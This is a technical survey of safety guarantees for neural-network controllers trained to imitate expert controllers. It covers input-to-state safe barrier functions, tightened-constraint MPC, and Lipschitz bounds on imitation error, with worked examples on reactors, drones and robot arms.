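Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, turned this reasoning into a general definition, building on a notion that Romdlony and Jayawardhana had introduced two years earlier. The machine receives k(x) + d(t) instead of the expert's command k(x), where d may vary over time but never exceeds δ in size. For a learned controller, d is the imitation error with its sign reversed. The enlarged safe set is

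C_δ = {x : h(x) ≥ −γ(δ)}

where γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The system is input-to-state safe if C_δ is forward invariant under every such d. For the tool, γ(δ) = δ/2. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) reads the property as a bound on the largest safety violation.

Even if an expert controller is safe, a bounded error in its commands can cause an unbounded violation. Kolathaya and Ames give the example dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the requirement x ≤ 2. A command of u = 0 is safe because x then shrinks toward zero. But if a constant error of 1 is added to the command at x = 2, x initially grows at a rate of 2 and reaches infinity after about 0.69 time units. This happens because the effect of the error is proportional to x², so it grows faster than the −x term that would bring the system back to safety.

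Their remedy is an expert that pushes harder wherever an error would have more effect. Suppose it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + φ‖G‖²

for some φ > 0. With the error included, completing the square gives

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + φ‖G‖² − ‖G‖δ
= −α(h) + φ(‖G‖ − δ/(2φ))² − δ²/(4φ)
≥ −α(h) − δ²/(4φ)

With α(h) = λh, the overshoot in h is at most δ²/(4φλ), and G no longer needs an upper bound. In the example, setting φ = λ = 1 gives x ≤ 2.25 for an error of 1. This bound is conservative because, at x = 2, the modified controller commands −4, where the original expert commanded zero, and x decreases at a rate of 14.

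*Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that this caution can keep a system farther from the edge of its safe set even when there is no error. In its example, a gap x₁ closes at speed x₂, the command changes the speed, and h = x₁ − x₂. The error varies between −3 and 3. Raising φ from 1 to 10 lowers the bound on the overshoot from 2.25 to 0.225. But without an error, the modified controller stops at a gap of 2 with φ = 1 and 11 with φ = 10, while the original stops at 1. Alan and colleagues therefore let the extra push fade as h grows, so that it acts mainly near the edge. They applied this version to cruise control for a heavy truck.

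### From training samples to a safety guarantee

Input-to-state safety requires an error bound in every state that matters, but engineers measure errors only at recorded states. Cosner and colleagues connect the two. Their expert receives a command k_nom(x) from an ordinary controller and solves

minimize ‖v − k_nom(x)‖²
subject to ∇h·f + Gv − φ‖G‖² − a − b‖v‖ ≥ −α(h)

The parameter φ protects against command errors, while a and b account for differences between the machine's recorded and actual states.

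The learned controller k_θ, which acts on the sensor reading c(x), must meet three conditions:

- **Samples near the boundary:** every point on the boundary of the safe set lies within a distance r₁ of a recorded state.
- **Small error on the samples:** the network's command differs from the expert's by at most M_e in every recorded state.
- **Limited steepness:** the sensor and the network together have a Lipschitz constant L in a band that extends a distance r₂ to either side of the boundary.

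Let r₃ = r₁ + r₂. For sufficiently large φ, a and b, the theorem guarantees that the system never leaves the set

h(x) ≥ α⁻¹(−(L·r₃ + M_e)²/(2φ))

The proof has five steps:

1. Take any state x in the band. A boundary point lies within r₂ of it, and a recorded state x₁ lies within r₁ of that point, so x₁ is at most r₃ away from x.
2. At x₁ the expert satisfies its condition. Between x₁ and x, the quantities ∇h·f, α(h) and φ‖G‖² change by at most their Lipschitz constants times r₃. Setting a to at least the sum of these changes covers them. Similarly, b must be at least r₃ times the Lipschitz constant of G.
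3. The remaining error is the difference between the network's command at x and the expert's at x₁. The network's command changes by at most L·r₃ between the two states, and at x₁ it differs from the expert's by at most M_e. The total is at most δ = L·r₃ + M_e.
4. Completing the square gives dh/dt ≥ −α(h) − δ²/(4φ).
5. On the boundary of the enlarged set, the right-hand side is not negative, so by Nagumo's theorem the system cannot leave. This requires φ to be large enough for the enlarged set's boundary to lie inside the band.

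The paper has 2φ where the fourth step gives 4φ. Its result is still correct but looser than the one with 4φ. When α(h) = λh, it allows twice the overshoot.

For the speed-controlled tool, the boundary is the single point x = 0. Suppose a recorded state lies within 0.1 mm of this point and the band extends 0.4 mm to each side, so r₃ = 0.5 mm. Let M_e = 0.1 mm/s and L = 2 per second. Then δ = 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 mm/s, of which 1.0 mm/s comes from the distance to the sample. Even if more training reduced M_e to zero, δ would fall only to 1.0 mm/s.

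The theorem also requires a = 1 mm/s for this tool, while b can be zero because G is constant. With φ = 1 mm/s, the expert has to stop 1 mm before the fixture. The paper's formula guarantees an overshoot of at most 0.30 mm, or 0.15 mm with 4φ. This tool never actually touches the fixture, because at contact the network would already be backing it out at 1.5 mm/s or more.

Larger parameters are not always possible. A command v can raise dh/dt by at most ‖G‖‖v‖, but the expert's condition requires an extra margin of b‖v‖. If b exceeds ‖G‖ in some state, no command helps, and the expert can meet its condition there only if the system's drift already satisfies it. Raising φ can also raise the required a, because a includes the change in φ‖G‖². Denser samples help with both a and b because they reduce r₃.

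### Why data on the boundary are enough for safety

A system can leave the enlarged set only by passing through the band around the boundary, where the network has learned to push it back. The network's commands deeper inside the set do not affect the guarantee. Compounding error does not affect it either, because the theorem does not require the network to follow the expert's path. The two-system example of Simchowitz and colleagues relied on demonstrations that left out the states where the expert corrects deviations, whereas sampling the whole boundary includes states that the expert might never visit on its own.

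A network with no data from the interior of the safe set may act uselessly there. The tool's network could command a retreat at every distance, which would be safe but never complete the task. Cosner and colleagues therefore add a corollary in which recorded states cover the whole safe set. The guarantee is the same, and the network has examples of what to do away from the boundary.

Sampling only the boundary saves a lot of data when the state has few variables. On a square grid with 100 points per side, 396 of the 10,000 points lie on the edge. A six-joint arm has 12 state variables, so even ten points per variable make a grid of a trillion points. About 93% of those lie on the edge, so sampling only the boundary saves just 7% of the data.

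### The pendulum and the race car

Both simulations used MobileNetV2, a standard image-recognition network with about 3.4 million parameters. The network sent its commands directly to the simulated machine, which applied each one until the next image arrived.

| | Inverted pendulum | Race car |
|---|---|---|
| Network's input | Image and angular speed | Driver's view |
| Command | Torque | Forward speed and turning rate |
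| Commands per second | 100 | 60 |
| Sampling distance r₁ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| φ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Length of the main runs | 1 s | 3 s |
| Lowest value of h | 0.028 | 0.030 |

The pendulum's safe set was an ellipse in angle and angular speed, extending to 45° from upright. Its ordinary controller applied some torque against gravity but could not keep the pendulum up. The car's ordinary controller could drive around the track, but not safely. In a 15-second comparison from one starting point, it left the safe set, while the expert and the network stayed inside.

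The value of h stayed positive in every run, so no run left the original safe set, let alone the enlarged one. But these runs do not test the theorem's bound. Because the Lipschitz constants were hard to estimate, Cosner and colleagues chose parameters for the car that they describe as "likely much smaller" than the guarantee requires. For the pendulum, they calculated a and b with r₁ instead of the larger r₃ that appears in the proof. Testing the bound would require measuring M_e and L, calculating the permitted overshoot, and then looking for starting states from which the system comes close to that limit.

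The values 0.028 and 0.030 are also weak evidence of a reserve. Neither is a distance, since the car's h combines squared distances with a term for its heading. Each is the minimum over many runs, so it may be the value at a starting state near the edge. The runs were also short, and in the pendulum's simulated dynamics, a small tilt from rest grows by only about 54% in one second without control. The simulations do show that a network can learn usable safety behavior from images recorded only on the boundary.

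### Motors that cannot push back

All these bounds assume that the expert can command the extra push. The braking tool from earlier cannot do so at the edge of its safe set, where it already needs full braking power.

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, derive the exact limit. Let R be the amount by which the strongest available command exceeds the ordinary CBF condition:

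R = ∇h·f + α(h) + max Gu

where the maximum is over all commands u that the motors can carry out. If R is positive, the extra push is possible exactly when φ ≤ R/‖G‖². If R is negative, the machine cannot meet even the ordinary condition, and no choice of φ helps.

For the braking tool, R is zero at the edge. With the more cautious h from earlier, which is based on braking at only 1.5 m/s², R is 0.13 m/s at a speed of 0.4 m/s, and φ can be as large as 1.9 m/s³. A network that brakes 0.1 m/s² too weakly then keeps the tool inside the new safe set, because the tool still brakes at 1.9 m/s², more than the 1.5 m/s² used in h. But the tool needs 53 mm of clearance at 0.4 m/s instead of 40 mm.

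Li and colleagues also use the example of Alan and colleagues and limit the command to between −15 and 15. One of the settings they tried requires an extra push of about 55 at the edge of the safe set. In their simulation of a car behind a braking vehicle, a hand-tuned controller sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits, while one designed with their condition did not. But their condition assumes that h is a valid barrier function, which *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls notoriously hard to verify, especially for nonlinear systems with tight command limits.

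### Old measurements and held commands

A digital controller holds each command while the state changes, so the command is based on an old state. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) analyze this mismatch as another bounded error. If the state has moved a distance q since the measurement, the command from a controller with Lipschitz constant L_k is wrong by at most L_k·q, so a steeper controller can overshoot more for the same delay.

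The slope calculated earlier is 25 per second squared, so a 20 ms delay at 0.4 m/s makes the braking tool's safety filter wrong by 0.2 m/s². This is twice the imitation error of a network that brakes at 1.9 instead of 2.0 m/s², and the two errors can add up.

Holding each command until the next one arrives also limits how much a stronger pull can reduce the overshoot. Suppose the speed-controlled tool receives a command every 10 ms and may approach at up to 200x mm/s when it is x mm from the surface, so λ is 200 per second. From 1 mm away, it can move at 200 mm/s, travel 2 mm before the next command, and end up 1 mm past the surface even without imitation error. To prevent this, λ can be at most 100 per second. With an imitation error of 1 mm/s, the tightest limit on overshoot that can be guaranteed is then 0.01 mm.

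Faster sampling shrinks such violations but does not eliminate them, as with ATACOM, so Bahati and colleagues strengthen the expert's condition. The system then stays in its original safe set between samples, which they demonstrate in simulated cruise control. For a known delay, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) stores the most recent commands and uses them to predict the state in which the next one will take effect. A network that imitates such an expert would also need those commands as inputs. The simulated pendulum and car had no delay beyond the time between images.

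### Barrier functions that are too flat

Input-to-state safety limits the value of h, but the engineer needs a limit in millimeters. For the speed-controlled tool, h = x and h = eˣ − 1 (with x in mm) describe the same safe set. The second function flattens out beyond the surface and never falls below −1. With λ = 2 per second, the guarantees are:

| Largest error | Overshoot bound with h = x | Overshoot bound with h = eˣ − 1 |
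|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 1.9 mm/s | 0.95 mm | 3.0 mm |
| 2 mm/s | 1 mm | None |

In the last row, the guarantee for the flat function is h ≥ −1, which is true at any depth, so the proof no longer limits how far the tool can go. The tool would still stop after about 0.7 mm if the motors can deliver the required speeds, because this expert backs out very fast once past the surface.

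Kolathaya and Ames exclude this case by limiting the size of the error. Bahati and colleagues assume that states with slightly negative h are always close to the safe set. Cosner and colleagues require that h have a nonzero slope on the boundary and that the sets of states with h between −c and c be bounded. These conditions ensure that a sufficiently small change in h corresponds to a small change in distance, but they don't determine how small. To get a number, engineers need the lower bound on the slope of h described earlier.

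### Lipschitz constants that nobody knows

The theorem of Cosner and colleagues uses Lipschitz constants for the network and for several functions of the dynamics. A common way to estimate such a constant is to take the largest ratio of output difference to state difference over many pairs of states. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that this gives only a lower bound, because the function may be steeper between the samples. The number of samples that paper's own certification method needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If the network takes camera input, the constant must also account for how the image changes with the state, and the image may change abruptly when an object comes into view.

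The cruise-control simulation of Li and colleagues shows how easy it is to underestimate a Lipschitz constant. They use a constant of 0.2 for h to extend their condition from 2,000 sampled states to the whole safe set. But h is the distance to the car in front minus a safe distance that depends only on the two cars' speeds. It changes by 1 for every meter of distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1. The theorem itself still holds, but it does not cover the controller they simulated.

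### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

With the quadratic term φ‖G‖² alone, the proven bound allows some violation for even the smallest error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) replaces this term with γ₁‖G‖ + γ₂‖G‖². Errors up to γ₁ then cause no violation. A larger error δ lowers the bound on dh/dt by (δ − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so the safe set grows gradually. Designers can build this expert without knowing the size of the error, but they need that size to calculate what the expert guarantees.

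For the speed-controlled tool with λ = 2 per second, φ = 1 and γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5 produce the same expert, which stops 0.5 mm early. The bounds on the overshoot differ:

| Largest error | Quadratic term only | Both terms | Actual worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm/s | 0.03 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 1 mm/s | 0.13 mm | 0.06 mm | 0 |
| 2 mm/s | 0.50 mm | 0.56 mm | 0.50 mm |
| 3 mm/s | 1.13 mm | 1.56 mm | 1.00 mm |

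The newer bound is better for small errors and slightly worse for large ones. Nanayakkara and colleagues can strengthen any valid barrier function in this way when the command has no limits, but the braking tool has the same difficulty as before when it does.

Another approach reduces the number of network inputs. In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) give the network the coefficients of the safety conditions instead of the state. With N conditions and m commands, the network has N(m + 1) + 1 inputs. An arm with six motors and one barrier condition needs 8, however many state variables it has. They show by rescaling that training on a bounded range of coefficients is enough. If the network's error stays below a bound and the barrier function is input-to-state safe, the system remains close to its safe set.

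Mestres and colleagues simulated a point robot among three round obstacles. From the starting points they tried, the network steered the robot around the obstacles but only brought it near the target, which the exact controller reached. This method still needs the state to calculate the coefficients, so it cannot replace an expert on a machine that has only a camera.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) approximates the barrier function instead of the command. If the error in the function's value is at most ε, the system converges to an ε-neighborhood of the safe set instead of staying strictly inside the set. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) extends input-to-state safety to disturbances that, unlike imitation error, do not act through the command, as can happen with a gust of wind. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots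 via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the original form of input-to-state safety to humanoid robots whose commands have bounded disturbances.

Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, also prove a network safe, but without comparing it to its expert. They bound the nonlinear functions inside the network. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, the common function tanh lies between two straight lines with slopes of 0.76 and 1. With such bounds, a set of matrix inequalities can show that every run from a certain ellipsoid of starting states respects the limits and settles at the target. Training enforces these inequalities while the network learns to imitate the expert, so the guarantee holds even where the imitation is poor. The method requires a machine with linear dynamics, and Yin and colleagues set all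 the network's constant offsets to zero, which restricts the commands it can learn.

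## Tightening the expert's limits so that errors cause no violation

The speed-controlled tool needed only one margin. Stopping it 0.5 mm early allowed for network errors of up to 1 mm/s. Model predictive control (MPC) plans many steps ahead, and an early error can grow over later steps, so an MPC expert needs a separate margin for each step.

Hertneck and colleagues turned this idea into a design procedure in 2018:

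1. Choose a number ε, the largest command error that the expert must tolerate.
2. Treat the imitation error as a disturbance that can shift the command by up to ε at every step, in the worst direction. Design an MPC expert that keeps the machine within its limits under any such disturbance.
3. Record this expert's commands and train a network on them until its error stays below ε.

The engineer chooses the error bound ε before training the network. Any network error within ε is then a disturbance the expert already tolerates, whatever the network's architecture or training method.

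An ordinary MPC gives no such assurance, because its best plan often runs along a limit. Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019) point out in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* that with hard limits on the state, the disturbance an ordinary MPC tolerates can be arbitrarily small or even zero.

### A margin for each step of the plan

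The simplest way to calculate the margins uses two Lipschitz constants of the dynamics. The input constant L_u limits how far a wrong command can move the next state, and the growth constant L_x limits how much an existing deviation can grow in one step. A command error of at most ε therefore moves the next state by at most L_u·ε. If noise can add up to ν, the total is

w = L_u·ε + ν

Let r_n be the largest possible distance between the planned and the actual state after n steps. One step later, this distance is at most L_x·r_n + w. Starting from r₀ = 0, the sum is

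r_n = w(1 + L_x + … + L_x^(n−1)) = w(L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1)

or n·w if L_x is 1. This is the recursion for growing deviations from earlier, with worst-case constants.

Alsmeier and colleagues (2026) build their expert from these margins. The state planned for n steps ahead must stay at least r_n from every limit, and every planned command must stay at least ε from the command limits. They take this scheme from a robust MPC that Limón, Alamo and Camacho published in 2002. The 2026 design extends *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025), which combined a Lipschitz bound on the network's error with existing robust MPC methods.

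### Why the expert never runs out of plans

The margins would be useless if the machine could reach a state from which no plan satisfies them. An MPC problem is feasible in a state if at least one plan satisfies all its constraints. It is recursively feasible if feasibility now implies feasibility at every later step. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* proves this property for margins of the same kind by reusing the previous plan:

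1. The expert has a valid plan of N steps. The network sends the plan's first command with an error of at most ε, so the machine lands within w of the planned state.
2. Keep the other N − 1 commands of the old plan. From the slightly wrong state, they lead to states that differ from the old ones by at most L_x^i·w after i more steps.
3. A state that was i + 1 steps ahead is now only i steps ahead. It used to need a margin of r_(i+1) and now needs only r_i. The difference is L_x^i·w, which is the largest possible deviation, so the state still satisfies its constraint.
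4. The new plan is one command short. The old plan ended in the terminal region, and the new path reaches that region or comes close to it. The designer chooses the region so that its backup controller, starting from anywhere that close, brings the machine back inside within one step. The backup controller's command completes the plan.

In the reactor example below, the old plan kept a margin of 0.0496 mol/L from the limits at its ninth step. That state is now eight steps ahead, where the required margin is only 0.0415 mol/L. The first error can have moved it by at most 0.0081 mol/L, the difference between the two margins.

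A valid plan therefore exists at the next step, and by induction at every later step. The real limits then hold exactly, without the small overshoot that input-to-state safety allows. Every valid plan starts at the machine's current state, where the margin is zero, so that state satisfies the real limits. The network's command also satisfies the command limits, because it is within ε of a command that lies at least ε inside them.

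The network never solves the optimization problem, but the proof still requires the problem to be feasible, because in a state without a valid plan there is no expert command to imitate and the error is undefined. The proof also assumes that the machine starts in a feasible state and that the network's error stays below ε in every state the machine visits.

### The reactor and the drone

The simulated reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues has four concentrations, each of which must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. Every 30 seconds, the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L. The expert plans ten steps, or five minutes, ahead. The growth constant is 1.11, the input constant is 0.05, the error bound is 0.05 mol/L and the noise is at most 0.001. This gives

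w = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.0035

r₉ = 0.0035 × (1.11⁹ − 1)/0.11 ≈ 0.050

Each range is 0.40 mol/L wide and loses 0.050 at both ends, so about a quarter of it is gone by the ninth step. The command range shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40 mol/L. With the same constants, a longer plan would soon leave nothing:

| Steps ahead | Margin (mol/L) | Range left (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0035 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.356 |
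| 9 | 0.050 | 0.301 |
| 15 | 0.120 | 0.159 |
| 19 | 0.199 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.225 | None |

An expert that planned 21 steps ahead would have no valid plan from any state.

Their second example is a drone that moves only vertically. Its altitude may vary within a 60 m range and its vertical speed within a 50 m/s range. The expert tolerates a thrust error of 3 N and plans 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. With a growth constant of 1.05, the margin after 29 steps is 9.41, in meters for altitude and in meters per second for speed. This margin removes 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range. Alsmeier and colleagues call this tightening substantial and describe the 30-step horizon as a compromise between planning further ahead and being too cautious.

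Much of this loss comes from the method rather than from the drone. The growth constant allows for every deviation growing by 5% per step in any direction. A constant thrust error of 3 N on this 1 kg drone changes its speed by at most about 4.4 m/s in 29 steps, and its altitude by about 3 m. Margins of that size would remove about 10% of the altitude range and 17% of the speed range. Calculating these margins requires analyzing the dynamics more closely, which is easy for a drone with two state variables but much harder for a complicated machine.

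### How feedback keeps the margins bounded

The margins above also assume that nothing corrects a deviation before the plan ends, but in operation the controller measures the state at every step and responds to it. Feedback-tube methods account for this correction. A tube is a region around the planned path that is certain to contain the actual path, and feedback can keep it narrow.

Hertneck and colleagues use such a tube. They assume that the system is incrementally stabilizable, meaning that some feedback law can steer the machine from a nearby state toward any permitted path. To express this, they use a function V(x, z) that behaves like the squared distance between the actual state x and the planned state z:

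c_l‖x − z‖² ≤ V(x, z) ≤ c_u‖x − z‖²

V(x⁺, z⁺) ≤ ρ·V(x, z), with ρ < 1

Here x⁺ and z⁺ are the states one step later, when the feedback law corrects the actual path. Because V behaves like a squared distance, the deviation shrinks by a factor of about √ρ per step. If we scale the limits so that they read Hx ≤ 1, the tightened limits for k steps ahead are

Hx ≤ 1 − τ_k, with τ_k = τ(1 − √ρ^k)/(1 − √ρ)

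The number τ is roughly proportional to the tolerated command error. The formula for τ_k has the same form as the one for r_n, but its growth factor is below 1, so τ_k never exceeds τ/(1 − √ρ), however long the plan is. If feedback could shrink deviations in the reactor of Alsmeier and colleagues by 10% per step, the margin would never exceed 0.035 mol/L.

The proof of recursive feasibility uses the feedback law to correct the old plan, which shows that a valid new plan exists. The law need not run on the machine, and the optimizer is free to find a better plan. But the law's corrections need room in the command range, so the command limits also become tighter with each step.

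Hertneck and colleagues tested the design on a different simulated reactor, which drifts away from its target without control. Its two state variables, a temperature and a concentration, must stay within 0.2 of their target values. The expert plans 180 steps ahead and tolerates an error of 0.0051 in the coolant flow, which can range from 0 to 2. With ρ = 0.9913, a deviation shrinks by about 0.4% per step. Even so, the limits tighten by only about 27% over the whole plan, from 0.2 to 0.145. With an endless plan, they would tighten by about 50%. The state limits alone would require about a quarter of this tightening, and the rest leaves room for the feedback law's commands.

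The optimization took 0.71 seconds on average, although the reactor needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. The network took 3 ms.

Pin and colleagues published a similar method in 2013, with margins based on a Lipschitz constant. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that in their reactor example this earlier method would tolerate a command error of at most about 10⁻⁴¹. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores numbers to about 16 significant digits, so it could not represent a difference that small between two typical commands.

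The length of the plan explains most of the gap. Hertneck and colleagues explain that Lipschitz margins grow exponentially with the number of steps for unstable systems. Even a growth constant of 1.11 multiplies a deviation by more than 100 million over 180 steps. The 2026 design uses this older type of margin and works because its plans are short.

Short plans do not always work, since a controller has to plan far enough ahead to brake or cool in time. Feedback tubes allow longer plans but require more analysis. Alsmeier and colleagues caution that adding a feedback law does not by itself keep the tube narrow, because the designer must also prove that the law shrinks deviations. Their expert requires only the two Lipschitz constants and a suitable terminal region.

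Köhler and colleagues make feedback tubes less restrictive by letting the optimizer calculate the tube's size for each plan. If a machine's model is less accurate at high speed, a fast plan gets wider margins than a slow one. The optimizer therefore tends to avoid states where the model is unreliable. The method needs only a few constants that describe V and the feedback law, so the computation takes moderately longer than for ordinary MPC.

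### The cost of a large error bound

A larger ε makes the network easier to train but leaves the expert a smaller operating range. If the reactor's error bound doubled from 0.05 to 0.10 mol/L, each concentration range would be 42% smaller by the ninth step instead of 25% smaller.

Tighter limits hurt performance more when the plant has to operate close to them. The reactor's target of 0.25 mol/L is in the middle of every range, so tighter limits hardly matter once the reactor reaches it. A plant that made the most product at 0.42 mol/L would lose much more, because its expert could not plan to stay there. The concentration planned for nine steps ahead must be below about 0.40 mol/L.

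The design fails if ε is too large, because the tightened command limits may leave no permitted command, or the backup controller may be unable to absorb the deviation at the end of the plan. Hertneck and colleagues check during the design that the backup controller can absorb this deviation, and they lower ε if it cannot. In the design of Alsmeier and colleagues, the largest ε that meets this condition falls in proportion to 1/L_x^(N−1), so a longer plan requires a more accurate network.

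*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* uses an expert that tolerates an error of only 0.00026 in a simulated system with commands between −2 and 2. The bound had to be this small to ensure that the system settles at its target. On a grid of starting states 0.01 apart, the tighter limits made only 95 additional points infeasible. However, the small bound made training more demanding. It took 6 million examples and a network with eight hidden layers, even though the system has only two state variables. In 500,000 simulated runs, the network violated no constraints.

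Changing ε also changes the expert's commands in some states, so the old recordings no longer match the controller that the network must imitate. Alsmeier and colleagues recorded about 6.4 million commands for their reactor. At their average of 20.73 ms per optimization, repeating the recording would take about 37 hours on one processor thread. The whole procedure took Hertneck and colleagues roughly 500 hours on a desktop computer, for a reactor with only two state variables.

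Engineers therefore have a reason to choose a generous ε at the start, and the resulting expert can be far too cautious. The reactor network's largest error was 0.0014 mol/L on its training examples and 0.00086 mol/L in the test runs. An expert built for an error of 0.0014 mol/L, about one thirty-sixth of the bound, would give up only about 8% of each range, mostly because of noise. But engineers can't lower ε and keep the same network, because the new expert would need new recordings and a new network, whose error might be larger. The largest error observed in a test is also not a proven maximum.

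### Experiments on real machines

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues tried this approach on a KUKA LBR4+ robot arm in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019). The arm had to follow a moving target with its tip without hitting itself or nearby obstacles. The controller commanded the accelerations of four joints. Joint speed was limited to 2.3 rad/s and acceleration to 8 rad/s².

An expert for a real machine must tolerate errors in its model as well as errors in the imitation. Nubert and colleagues split the total disturbance w that the expert tolerates into two parts:

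w_imitation = w − w_model

The less accurate the model, the smaller the error that the network may make. To estimate the model's error, they compared predicted with measured movements and found a deviation of at most 0.06. For the MPC that ran directly on the arm, they assumed a deviation of up to 0.1 to be safe. By the formula, a network that imitated this MPC could have made an error of up to 0.04, the difference between the two. The deviation grew with acceleration, so a bound that depends on acceleration could have made the expert less cautious during slow movements.

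The margins came from a feedback tube, and here the feedback law ran on the robot 1,000 times per second, while the optimizer supplied a new plan every 400 ms. In thousands of runs with different starting states and targets, the arm never came close to hitting an obstacle. Nubert and colleagues describe this as safe but conservative operation.

Those runs used the MPC itself. To train a network, they designed a second expert that computed a new plan every 40 ms. To make this expert easier to imitate, they kept the constraint that stops the arm from hitting itself but dropped the constraints for avoiding other obstacles. The network had 20 hidden layers and about 5 million parameters, and it learned from about 50 million examples. It needed about 1 ms per command, about 200 times less than the MPC. The arm responded to a new target within 40 ms instead of 400 to 800 ms.

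The network met the required error bound in only about 90% of the sampled states, so the proof did not cover it. Nubert and colleagues observed no failures in their reported experiments, but the network sometimes exceeded the acceleration limits. They attribute this mainly to a strong feedback law combined with noisy measurements. Their tightening also leaves no margin for the first command of each plan, so an imitation error could exceed an acceleration limit even without noise. Hertneck and colleagues' design includes a margin for that error.

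Later hardware tests add little evidence about proven margins. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (2023) combines imitation with tubes for a robot driven by propellers. For one maneuver, its designers tightened the safe plan's thrust limits conservatively, leaving just enough thrust to complete the maneuver within the position and speed limits. They credit this caution for the successful real-world flight, which needed no further tuning. The flight supports using generous margins, but the designers chose these thrust limits by judgment rather than calculating them from a bound on the network's error.

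*Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* also tested its network on a real wrench. Its expert uses soft constraints instead of tightened ones, so the design does not ensure that the wrench stays within its limits when the network makes an error.

The wrench's hammer must not travel more than 12 mm. In a simulation of 40 impacts, it stayed within this limit under both the expert and the network but repeatedly exceeded it under an ordinary speed controller. In the hardware test, the network took over from the speed controller and ran the wrench for one second. The hammer stayed within its limit, but the resistance was moderate and it had done so under the speed controller too. With the network in control, the angle at impact settled at about 0.16 rad instead of the intended 0.20. The researchers suspect a mismatch between their model and the real wrench,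 the kind of error that Nubert and colleagues would have subtracted from the network's allowance.

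## Proving that the error stays below the bound

An expert with tightened limits protects the machine only if the network's error stays below ε in every state the machine visits. Training measures the error only in the recorded states. Engineers can prove a bound for all the other states, or run the network from many random starting states and estimate how often its error exceeds ε.

### A bound for the states between the samples

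Alsmeier and colleagues prove their bound with the triangle inequality. Let x be any state and y the nearest recorded state. The difference between the expert's and the network's commands at x is at most the sum of three parts:

1. Between x and y, the expert's command changes by at most L_E·‖x − y‖, where L_E is the expert's Lipschitz constant.
2. At y, the two commands differ by at most ε_D, the largest error on the recorded states.
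3. Between y and x, the network's command changes by at most L_N·‖x − y‖, where L_N is the network's Lipschitz constant.

Therefore

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ε_D + (L_E + L_N)·‖x − y‖

and the error is at most ε wherever a recorded state lies within

δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_E + L_N)

Engineers can calculate δ before they record any training data, as long as they commit to values for ε_D and L_N that the network must later meet. For the reactor with four concentrations, the allowed error was 0.05 mol/L and the planned training error 0.01. With L_E = 3.1531 and L_N = 3.5, the radius is

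δ = (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.1531 + 3.5) ≈ 0.0060

In four dimensions, the center of a grid cell is exactly one grid spacing away from its corners, so a grid with a spacing of 0.0060 is just dense enough. Covering the estimated set of states from which the expert can keep the reactor safe took 6,417,883 samples at this spacing.

The training program kept the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 3.5. This constant is at most the product of the layers' constants, so whenever the product exceeded 3.5 after a training step, the program shrank all the weight matrices by the same factor. For example, if the product reached 4.0, the program would multiply each of the four matrices by 0.967 to bring it back to 3.5. The final network had a product of 3.4999.

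The network's largest error on the training samples was 0.0014 mol/L, so the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.041 everywhere. In 100 simulated runs of 160 steps each, the largest error was 0.00086, about one forty-eighth of the bound, and the reactor stayed within its limits at every step. The bound is so much larger because it assumes that the expert's and the network's commands diverge between samples as fast as their Lipschitz constants allow, whereas a well-trained network's commands mostly change with the expert's.

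### More state variables, many more samples

Sampling at a fixed density becomes very slow as the number of state variables grows. The next table uses the reactor's radius and an assumed range of 0.40 for every state variable. The times are based on the reactor expert's average of 20.73 ms per sample.

| State variables | Samples | Time to record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 | 46 seconds |
| 4 | 20 million | 4.7 days |
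| 6 | 290 billion | 190 years |
| 12 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ years |

The reactor needed about a third of the 20 million samples because its safe set fills only part of the box. Many processors can share the work, but no computer could record the samples needed for a six-joint arm, which has twelve state variables.

Even a problem with two variables can require a lot of data if the controllers are steep. For the vertically moving drone, Alsmeier and colleagues used Lipschitz constants of 20 for the expert and 25 for the network. The allowed error was 3 N and the planned training error was 2 N, which gave a radius of 0.022, so they needed 1,231,052 samples.

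### What the certificate leaves to estimates

The reactor's certificate depends on an unproven value of L_E. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated it by changing the state slightly at 10,000 points and measuring how much the expert's command changed. The largest ratio of command change to state change was 3.1531, which is only a lower bound on L_E. Training reached an error of 0.0014 instead of the planned 0.01, so the bound of 0.05 still holds if L_E is as high as 4.6, about 45% above the estimate. The Lipschitz constants of the reactor's dynamics and the boundary of its safe set are also numerical estimates.

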